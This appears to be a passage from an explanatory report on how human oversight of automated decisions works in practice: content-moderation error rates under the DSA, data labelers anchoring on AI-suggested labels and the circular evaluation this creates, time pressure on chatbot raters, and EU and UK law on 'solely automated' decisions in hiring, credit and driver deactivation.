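The law behind that fine, the Digital Services Act (DSA), also requires platforms to publish how many moderators they employ and how many moderation decisions they automate, as Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year. The first reports on a common template were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

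They must also report the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removals, and how they calculated them. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed, so calculating it requires examining posts that stayed up.

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). It removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1 percent of them without human review. Its EU audience grew from 150 million in October 2024 (Euronews, 2024) to 189 million monthly users, so the number of users per moderator rose from about 24,000 to about 51,000.

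TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automatic decisions in the second half of 2025 later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. At that rate, about 2.5 million decisions in those six months would have been wrong. TikTok (2025) had claimed 99.2 percent for the first half of the year, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the later report was the first to include comments.

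Other platforms divide the work differently. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which X, formerly Twitter, said human moderators handled 99.75 percent of the hateful posts it removed.

Agarwal and colleagues note that the DSA never defines "accuracy." A platform may re-examine a random sample of its removals, which is expensive but informative. It may instead count every removal as accurate unless it was successfully appealed, which lets the platform improve its score by granting fewer appeals.

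Outside auditors also audit platforms' compliance with the DSA. KPMG found that content moderation duties, especially complaint handling, received the most negative opinions in the latest audits.

### What appeals can prove

People who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts a platform removes, so their success rate is a poor estimate of the platform's error rate. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of successful appeals still gives a minimum for the number of mistakes. If a platform reverses 47,000 removals, it made at least 47,000 mistakes, regardless of how many other users never appealed.

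Let D be the number of automatic removals in some period, R the number of those that the platform later reversed, and b the share of wrong removals it had promised not to exceed. Some reversals may not be real admissions of error, for example if the user supplied new evidence. Let ε be the share of reversals like that. The platform has missed its target if

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

A 3 percent limit on mistakes allows 30,000 mistaken removals in a million. The platform reversed 47,000, so it missed its target unless more than 36 percent of those reversals were not real admissions of error. This calculation doesn't depend on who appealed or why, but it does assume that the reversals came from the same million removals and that the second reviewer applied the same standard as the first.

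User reports can set a similar upper limit on recall. If a platform correctly removed at most a million posts and later confirmed from user reports that it had missed 140,000 others, its recall was at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 88 percent. These reports partly make up for the moderator's blind spot because they come from people outside the system. True recall may be far lower, because users never report many harmful posts.

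Comparing appeals with an audit is not a good test of moderation quality. Suppose an audit finds that at most 20,000 removals were wrong, but the platform has already reversed 47,000. Agarwal and colleagues show that such a conflict is evidence of a faulty audit or faulty records. Worse moderation would not cause a conflict, because a sound audit would find the additional errors and its upper limit would rise.

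None of these methods can prove that moderation is good. Few reversals may mean that there are few errors, that users have given up on appealing, or that reviewers reject valid appeals. The DSA doesn't require platforms to promise an error rate in advance, so there is usually no b to test. Agarwal and colleagues propose adding one, but they haven't tried their method on real data.

According to Commission figures, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them.

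Users can also go to an independent dispute body. These bodies overturned 52 percent of the decisions in the disputes they resolved in the first half of 2025, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, but they reviewed only a little over 1,800 cases. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, also accepts complaints about posts that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so its reviewers see some posts that moderators don't.

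### Replacing moderators with AI

Appeals and audits matter more as platforms employ fewer moderators. TikTok has cut its EU moderation staff by 41 percent since October 2024, and Meta plans to replace 90 percent of its content review staff with AI. Agarwal and colleagues say human work has moved from deciding cases to measuring how well software decides them, though X's figures suggest this wasn't yet true everywhere in 2024.

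A person who reviews a wrong flag may choose "Ignore." When software acts alone, it removes the post, and the platform discovers the mistake only if the user appeals or an auditor picks that removal to check. An audit can estimate the overall error rate well and still miss a problem that affects few posts. Suppose one in 10,000 of TikTok's automatic removals is a harmless gardening post. There would be about 9,800 of these in six months, but a random sample of 10,000 removals would contain about one. Moderators who were paying attention would have canceled many of those flags, and an analyst could have noticed the pattern in the cancellations. Appeals might still reveal the problem, but less reliably for groups of users who seldom appeal.

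AI can process posts that no moderator would have seen. In Majumdar and colleagues' random sample of Bluesky posts, the best model found 67 percent of the unsafe posts, compared with 12 percent for the system Bluesky was using. About 45 percent of the posts the model flagged were harmless, so a platform that let it remove posts without human review would take down many harmless posts. A slightly less accurate model that anyone can download processed about 49 posts a minute, so about 50 copies could keep up with everything posted on Bluesky.

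The people who stay to test these models may have more power over them than moderators had, if they can get a model changed or withdrawn. They would still need to sample the posts the model left up. If they examine only removals, they will miss the posts it wrongly left up, as moderators working through the queue did.

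## Do data labelers check the models they help to train?

Unlike a moderator's decision, which settles what happens to one post, a data labeler's decision goes into a file with thousands of others. A training program then uses the whole file to change a model. Together, labelers can shape everything the model later does, but each has very little influence.

### How ratings become a reward

An annotator training a classifier might read each comment in a file and mark it "threat" or "not a threat." For each comment, the classifier estimates the probability that it is a threat, and the training program adjusts the classifier slightly to bring that estimate closer to the annotator's answer.

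Preference ratings need an extra step, because knowing that reply A is better than reply B doesn't tell us how good either one is. Developers commonly assume that each reply has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer either one is 50 percent. The training program adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to write the kinds of replies that score highly. The raters never see most of these replies.

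If 100 raters compare a fluent reply with a plainer but more accurate one, and 70 prefer the fluent one, a reward model that fits their choices exactly will score the fluent reply higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85. If one of the 70 notices a false claim and switches sides, the lead falls to ln(69/31), or 0.80, and the chatbot still learns to be fluent. Reversing the lead would take 21 raters switching sides. A new guideline requiring all raters to penalize false claims could reverse it at once, but the client, not the raters, writes the guidelines.

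Some workers now have more individual influence. Chatbots trained on ratings learned to sound clever without becoming reliable, and software can test whether code runs but not whether an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them." It describes Katya, a writer who joined several hundred people at the data company Mercor. They wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of what made those answers ideal, and other workers reviewed the results. If a developer uses such a list to score thousands of a model's attempts, one good criterion can improve many answers. But managers didn't tell Katya whose model she was training or why, and the project ended within days, so she had little chance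 to learn whether her criteria worked.

Developers can also use ratings to measure a model without training it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google said that ratings from Gemini's outside raters "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company see how well its systems work. That would bring the raters closer to checking the model, since bad ratings could persuade Google to change it, though the raters would have no say in that decision. According to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, WIRED saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that employs many of these raters, was using them to train a system that could rate answers automatically. If so, today's ratings could affect how Google judges later models, even if they never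 directly train Gemini.

### What the quality controls can catch

Labeling projects do check their labelers. The usual methods are test questions with known answers, comparisons between annotators and rulings by an expert.

Test questions, or gold questions, are good at catching people who click at random. Someone guessing on ten yes-or-no questions has only about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine right. But gold questions check whether an annotator gives the official answer. An annotator who marked down invented sources could fail the test under guidelines like those that rewarded such sources.

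Gold questions also cover only a small part of the data, because a project that already had all the right answers wouldn't need annotators. For the rest, most teams rely on agreement between annotators. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They distinguish reliability (repeating a measurement gives the same result) from validity (the result is correct). Agreement is evidence of reliability but doesn't establish validity, because annotators can all misunderstand a concept in the same way.

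Disagreement between annotators is also hard to interpret. When two of them differ over whether a comment is aggressive, one may have clicked the wrong button, the instructions may be ambiguous, or the comment may not contain enough information to decide. The question may also be a matter of taste, or the annotators' backgrounds may lead them to read the comment differently. Harvey and colleagues point out that these problems need different fixes. Retraining annotators, for instance, won't supply information the comment lacks.

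An expert adjudicator can resolve some of these cases. But if a project sends the expert only disagreements, the expert never sees a mistake that every annotator makes or copies.

A simple calculation shows how copying affects agreement. Five annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. A model that is also right 70 percent of the time suggests an answer. In the table, annotators either copy the suggestion or judge for themselves.

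| Chance that an annotator copies | Two annotators agree | One annotator is right | The majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 58 percent | 70 percent | 84 percent |
| 80 percent | 85 percent | 70 percent | 71 percent |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent |

As labelers copy a shared suggestion more often, their labels look more reliable, but the majority answer gets worse. When five people label independently, the majority can outvote one person's mistake, but if all five copy the same suggestion, they are effectively one source. Some measures of agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, correct for the agreement expected by chance but not for agreement caused by a shared suggestion.

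### 410 annotators and a list of suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what real annotators do with suggestions. They hired 410 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and collected more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators read each excerpt and ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" for someone whose relatives had influenced a health decision. Five people labeled each excerpt, and each person worked under only one condition.

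The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw the words "Suggested tags:" under the excerpt, followed by labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had chosen. For a third group, the line read "Suggested tags from AI:". A fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted among the answer options. The researchers repeated the second condition with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1. They also repeated the control and the second condition on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

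They then counted how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also chosen. If A is the set of labels that GPT-4 gave an excerpt and H is the set that enough annotators gave it, the overlap is

overlap = |A ∩ H| / |A|

The researchers averaged this over all the excerpts.

| Annotators who had to choose a label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40 percent | 81–87 percent |
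| At least 4 of 5 | 24 percent | 56–65 percent |
| All 5 | 8 percent | 28–38 percent |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. The 38 percent in the last row came from highlighting the suggestions in advance. Telling people that the tags came from AI didn't noticeably change how helpful they found the tags.

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions took longer than the control group, although copying suggestions might be expected to save time. The groups with suggestions averaged between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for the control group. Some of the extra time may have gone on a question that only they had to answer, about how useful the suggestions were. In Boston, too, people with suggestions took longer, at 84 seconds compared with 72.

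As a comprehension check, each annotator also received two excerpts, mixed in with the rest, on which at least 13 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. The failure rate was 11.6 percent overall and didn't differ significantly between conditions. Because the correct labels were so clear, these checks could detect only a basic misunderstanding. They couldn't show whether a suggestion had swayed someone on a debatable case, where most of the influence probably occurred.

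The assisted groups did well by the measures a manager would normally use. They took their time, passed the checks, agreed with one another more and felt more confident, but they were no longer judging independently. Automation bias often involves looking less carefully, but people can also read an excerpt with care and find the suggested label reasonable because several different labels would be reasonable for that excerpt.

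The experiment doesn't establish that the assisted labels were worse. An unassisted annotator facing 20 boxes may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion may bring them to mind. Agreement among people was only low to medium, so the control group's votes are an imperfect standard. Labels from experts who hadn't seen the suggestions would help to show how much of the difference was improvement and how much was deference. The researchers acknowledge that experts might defer less than workers from Prolific.

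Either way, someone using the labels would get a different picture of the conversations. Without suggestions, the annotators found four excerpts in which the speaker based their decision on data or research, but they found 19 when GPT-4's suggestions were listed under the text. A health department that wanted to know why people got vaccinated might have planned a different campaign depending on which set of labels it used.

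### Grading a model on its own suggestions

Researchers often use human labels as the answer key for testing a model. Schroeder and colleagues tested GPT-4 twice, first against the control group's labels and then against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

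Here, precision is the share of GPT-4's labels that the human majority also chose, and recall is the share of the majority's labels that GPT-4 also gave. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both are high.

GPT-4's average score over the 20 labels was 0.47 when measured against the control group's answers and 0.79 when measured against the answers of people it had assisted. GPT-4's own answers were the same in both tests, so the whole gain came from the change in the answer key. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its suggestions had influenced the key. On one label, about trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

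This makes the test circular, because the model proposes labels, people accept many of them, and the developer then counts the acceptances as evidence that the model was right. Schroeder and colleagues note that researchers don't ordinarily test a model on labels it has influenced. But many systems now have people approve a model's labels one by one, and anyone who later uses those labels as an answer key for the model is testing it this way.

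A circular test can also make a better model look worse. For example, an old model might get 70 of 100 yes-or-no items right, and a new model might get the same 70 right and ten more. Annotators review the old model's labels and correct only three of its 30 mistakes, all among the ten items that only the new model got right. The old model now matches 97 of the 100 approved labels. The new model matches 93, because seven of its correct answers are counted as errors. A company that trusted this test would keep the old model. If it also trained its next model on the approved labels, 27 of the training labels would be wrong.

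Asking a second model to check the labels has limited value, because if both models make the same mistake, the check will not catch it. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other, with an F1 score of 0.62, more closely than either model's labels matched those of the unassisted annotators.

One precaution is to have people label items before they see the model's answer. For *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this at the language-learning company Duolingo, partly because of the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. They used disagreements between the model and earlier annotators mainly to choose which items to review again.

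### Where the time limits come from

The annotators on Prolific had no time limit and spent an average of 35 minutes on the whole task. Google's outside raters describe working under tight limits. The reported figures come from different contractors and years, so they don't show that one time limit was cut from half an hour to a few minutes.

The report of a drop from 30 minutes to 15 comes from the Guardian's September 2025 investigation of GlobalLogic. A reader who summarized it on Slashdot, citing a rater the newspaper had interviewed, wrote that the company had cut the time per piece by that amount. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that one rater told the Guardian she was under pressure to work faster on medical topics, including chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined a patient in a parked car looking up the answer she was editing.

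The lowest figure is older and comes from Bloomberg, which saw documents that gave raters deadlines "as short as three minutes" for auditing an answer, according to OSNews. Those raters worked on Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* identifies their employers as Appen and Accenture.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that represents some of Google's contract workers, includes two accounts of five-minute tasks. One woman who worked for a subcontractor of GlobalLogic said she checked facts all day and had five minutes for each task. A rater at another contractor, Telus, said that a person who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task got paid for five, which halves the hourly pay of anyone who needs the extra time to do the job properly.

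Five minutes is enough to judge tone or formatting, but often not to check facts. A rater reading 240 words a minute needs three minutes and 20 seconds to read two replies of 400 words each. That leaves 100 seconds to look up every claim in both, choose between them and explain the choice. With a three-minute limit, the rater would run out of time before finishing the second reply.

The study surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. Of the 69 percent who had an expected time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 percent of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time, and only 13 percent said they had been adequately trained for every task they received. The union and its partner recruited people through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted those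 with complaints. Neither the survey nor the press reports measured how many errors raters missed under these limits.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater with five minutes to judge an answer on an unfamiliar subject can save time by asking a chatbot. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of doing their own research. If raters do this while judging Gemini's answers, the ratings are circular because Gemini is helping to evaluate its own output, even though the rating screen doesn't suggest a rating.

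Other annotators use AI without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks) to write free-text answers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed answers written by AI. Among the researchers with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had, which suggests that some of the others missed it. The paper cites earlier estimates that 30 to 40 percent of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and that 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

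These figures describe written answers, and the share of raters who let a chatbot choose between two replies may not be the same. That would also be harder to detect. The 44 researchers mostly relied on writing that sounded like AI or on suspiciously fast completion, and nine had workers who told them, but a click on "Response 1 is much better" has no writing style to check. NVIDIA's raters had to write a justification of at least ten words, which gives an investigator something to examine, but a chatbot can write that too.

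Standard quality controls are poorly suited to catching raters who use chatbots. A chatbot can answer many gold questions correctly, and raters who consult the same one will tend to agree. Among researchers who had seen AI-written answers and had prepared for them, warnings were the most common precaution, followed by questions that test workers' attention. About a third disabled copying and pasting. Such obstacles reduce the use of AI but don't eliminate it, and automatic detectors are unreliable, especially when the text has been paraphrased. Six of the 44 researchers kept the AI-written answers in their data without marking them.

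Velutharambath and colleagues add that AI assistance matters less for some purposes, such as looking up facts. A rater who uses a chatbot to find a source and then reads it may well produce a better rating. But if the rater only passes on the chatbot's judgment, the developer gets another model's opinion instead of the human one it paid for. Nine of the researchers who took the survey said they had used AI to answer parts of it.

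### Can a rater report a bad guideline?

Even if a rater has enough time, works without AI and finds a serious error, a low rating records only that one reply was bad. One evaluator told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a reply that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and claimed it could control the condition, which the evaluator knew was false. Nobody would learn from a low rating that the model gives dangerous medical advice, and the model could still give the same advice to a user that afternoon.

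Google's raters have a limited way to comment on what they rate. In December 2024, Engadget reported that GlobalLogic's raters could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. One contractor asked whether the point of skipping hadn't been to give the task to "someone better." Google defended the change by saying that raters can usefully judge style or formatting without being experts. That is true, provided that whoever uses the rating also reads the note. Otherwise, they may take a good score for a clearly written answer to mean that its medical advice is sound.

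Raters who dispute a decision about their own work may not get far either. In the same survey, only 14 percent said their employer had made the standards for staying in the job completely clear. A former worker on the platform Outlier said a reviewer without business expertise marked down an answer by someone who had it. The worker said managers preferred not to deal with the appeal and advised people to raise their average by completing more tasks. A company that handles complaints this way will also miss the ones that reveal a faulty guideline.

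Discussing cases with colleagues could help raters work out whether a problem lies with them or with the guidelines. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members had used them to distribute a survey on pay and conditions. It later forbade content moderators to ask each other too many questions, while still expecting 97 percent accuracy. Keeping raters apart can be justified, because their agreement means more if they haven't compared answers, but they could still talk after submitting their answers.

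Ricardo Levario, one of the survey's organizers, sent a whistleblower complaint to GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, and lost his job the following Monday. A labor complaint said his dismissal "resulted in a chill" on his co-workers' willingness to exercise their rights, according to Fortune (2025). The dispute was about pay and organizing, not about an unsafe answer, and GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Still, a rater who saw a colleague lose his job after complaining may hesitate to tell the same managers that their guidelines are wrong. Some workers have taken their concerns outside the company. In May 2023, a worker at Appen wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous," according to Slashdot.

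The project at Duolingo shows that annotators can help correct the rules they work under. The company had about 195,000 short texts with labels describing the person who might say them, such as "parent" or "vegetarian," but the original guidelines were vague. Gao and colleagues used a language model to find patterns in samples of the old labels, and language experts turned the useful patterns into new guidelines. Annotators then relabeled about 3,000 texts in 11 languages and flagged unclear cases, such as "I was vegetarian 10 years ago." The team discussed these cases and changed the guidelines for everyone when the same difficulty kept coming up. A senior expert also audited labels at random, which can catch mistakes even when no one disagrees about a label.

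The new rules changed some labels a great deal. Gao and colleagues compared old and new labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the speaker's gender, kappa was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The team had picked many texts on which the model and the old labels disagreed, so the full collection would probably show less change. Even so, no English annotator carefully following the old guidelines could have corrected the gender labels alone.

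Duolingo's annotators had advantages that most raters lack, including colleagues who could change the guidelines and would discuss difficult sentences with them. Only one person labeled each language, so the team couldn't use agreement between annotators as a check. Gao and colleagues don't report how many of the annotators' flags led to a change.

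## When does the law accept that a person was really involved?

A recruiter's careless click can end someone's job application, whereas a data labeler's adds only one label to a file of thousands. The applicant's legal rights may depend on whether the recruiter considered the application before clicking.

Under British and EU data protection law, a decision is "solely automated" if no person was meaningfully involved in it, even if somebody pressed the button. If such a decision is important enough, the organization has special duties, and in the EU it may not be allowed to decide that way at all. An organization can avoid these rules by having a person really consider each case, so it has an incentive to claim that someone did.

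### What follows from a "solely automated" decision

The EU's rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions with a legal effect, such as canceling a contract or refusing a social benefit, or with a "similarly significant" effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the regulation's own examples of a similarly significant effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

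EU regulators read the article as a ban with three exceptions. An organization may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision.

Britain inherited this rule and replaced it in February 2026. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organizations make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about the decisions and offer those same three rights. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

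Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a car insurer in *What is ADM?* (2026). The insurer's software reads drivers' social media posts, classifies each driver as "safe" or "unsafe" and uses the result to set a premium. The insurer has to provide the safeguards unless someone is meaningfully involved, such as an employee who really considers each premium.

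### The British test

Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision." The Act doesn't define "meaningful." Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Profiling means using software to analyze or predict things about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that a particular arrangement does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

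The regulator, the ICO, gave more detail on March 31, 2026, in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which is still a draft. Leiu summarizes the criteria in *Automated decision-making* (2026), written for the law firm Burges Salmon. The reviewer must look at the decision before it takes effect and be able to change it. They need enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and they must consider the data and factors behind the decision. These criteria apply to every decision the organization makes about a person, so occasional spot checks aren't enough.

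Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). The designers finish their work before the system makes any real decisions about people, so they can't influence a particular outcome.

These criteria largely overlap with causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions for effective oversight. As Leiu summarizes them, they deal less with reviewers who are tired or afraid to disagree. But Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an earlier post in which the regulator said reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalize them for overriding the system. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

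The rule about checking every decision also means that an analyst who spots a pattern of bad rejections and has the hiring software corrected doesn't count as involved in any of those rejections. This makes sense for a law that protects individuals, since the correction comes too late for the applicants already rejected.

Britain's intelligence services face a much looser test. For them, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would not count as entirely automated even if the reviewer approved everything unread, because the reviewer had that opportunity. Ordinary employers and insurers can't rely on the opportunity alone.

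The draft criteria may still change. The consultation on them closed on May 29, and the ICO's publication schedule lists the final version for "Winter 2026." On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming." The ICO is also preparing a code of practice, which will have a firmer legal footing. It gave companies until November 20 to submit evidence about AI agents for the code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

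### Green, amber and red

The ICO applied its test to hiring in a report released on the same day as the draft guidance. One chapter, *Meaningful human involvement*, gives a case study in which software scores each candidate's answers as red, amber or green. The manager can open all the answers and has been trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, so those decisions were solely automated.

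The manager had the same screen and the same authority for every candidate but used them only for some. They were therefore really involved in only some of the decisions in that hiring round, and a reader could not tell which ones from a description of the official procedure.

Suppose 300 people apply and the software marks 40 green, 60 amber and 200 red. The manager spends six minutes on each green candidate, or four hours in total, and three seconds on each red one, or ten minutes in total. The 200 rejections would be solely automated, even though anyone watching would see the manager working hard at reviewing applications. Giving every red candidate six minutes would take another 20 hours, which is roughly the work the employer bought the software to avoid.

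A manager who reads the green applications closely but spends three seconds on each red one is likely to catch only one kind of error, a weak candidate scored too high. The manager is likely to miss a strong candidate scored too low, much as a moderator never sees a harmful post that the software doesn't flag.

The case study gives no minimum time for a look to count as more than a glance, and a time limit wouldn't settle whether the manager was really involved. If a manager opens a red application and rejects it within ten seconds because the candidate lacks a license legally required for the job, the manager has arguably considered it properly.

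The ICO based its concerns on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to look at the scores and select candidates by hand. But the evidence indicated that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. They couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when many people applied, and there were frequent signs that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The employers volunteered, so they may not be typical, though those with something to hide were presumably the least likely to volunteer.

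These findings also cast doubt on surveys in which organizations describe their own practices. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a survey in which 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. In another survey it cites, 84 percent of organizations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs. The employer in the case study could honestly have answered in the first survey that it didn't automate decisions and in the second that it checked the AI's outputs.

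Employers now have two lawful options. They can involve a person meaningfully in the decision about each candidate, or they can admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards. If an employer wrongly believes it has chosen the first option, nobody considers its red candidates' applications or tells those candidates that they can ask for a person to do so.

Admitting the automation could lead to more real checking. If 20 of the 200 red candidates asked for human intervention, reviewing each for six minutes would take two hours. EU guidelines that the ICO has quoted require the reviewer to have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and to assess all the relevant data, including anything the candidate adds. Twenty candidates would then get a proper review instead of none. But the other 180 would get no review, and the candidates who ask for one are not necessarily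 those the software misjudged.

### SCHUFA's scores and Uber's drivers

In 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe and sells the result to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. A lender could then reply that one of its employees had decided, which would leave nobody responsible for an automated decision.

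According to Rijo's summary of the ruling, the court closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

Under this ruling, the score's influence matters more than the signature on the refusal. The ruling leaves somewhat unclear how strong that influence must be. For example, a bank's staff might study every application and still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, because the score is usually right. The case was only about credit, but the same reasoning might extend to a company that scores job applicants for employers who reject almost everyone with a low score. The ruling doesn't bind British courts, because it came after Britain left the EU.

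In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. Uber employees had taken part in the process, and the company said that a specialist team had investigated. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained what qualifications and knowledge they had. Putting the burden of proof on the company seems fair, since a driver can't see what happens inside its risk team.

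In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers when it flagged possible fraud or their customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which had received the drivers' original complaint, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention".

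Uber has appealed. It says the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. If Uber can show that people reviewed the permanent cases, the judges may have to decide, as the Amsterdam court did, whether those people made any difference.

In a 2025 draft, the Dutch authority had already argued that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning it into a list of conditions under which organizations may automate decisions, and stating that an organization may automate a decision even if a person could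 have made it. This would bring EU law closer to the British approach, but someone would still have to decide which decisions are solely automated.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a particular person, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system itself. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to make human oversight of "high-risk" systems possible before anyone relies on them. These systems include software for screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, and pricing life and health insurance.

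Article 14 places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some of them into the product and specifies others for the deployer, the organization that uses it. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

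Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much. In the vigilance experiments, urging observers to pay attention had no effect on how many signals they missed, though a warning about a specific bias might work better than a general plea.

The deployer's main duty, under Article 26, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This support arguably includes enough time to do the job, but the Act doesn't say how much time is enough or set a minimum hit rate. A provider could build a clear screen with a working override button, and a deployer could still give a well-trained manager only one afternoon to review 300 applications.

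The Act goes further for some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. It generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. How much the second person adds depends on whether the two work independently, and they may not if both are looking at the same suggested match.

The Act's duties for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators moved the date to December 2, 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant in the EU must rely mainly on Article 22 and other existing law.

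### 1.2 seconds per claim

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Rijo notes that California's rules on automated decisions will apply from January 2027. Elsewhere in the country, a person who objects to a rubber-stamped decision usually needs another legal basis, such as an insurance contract that promises a doctor's judgment.

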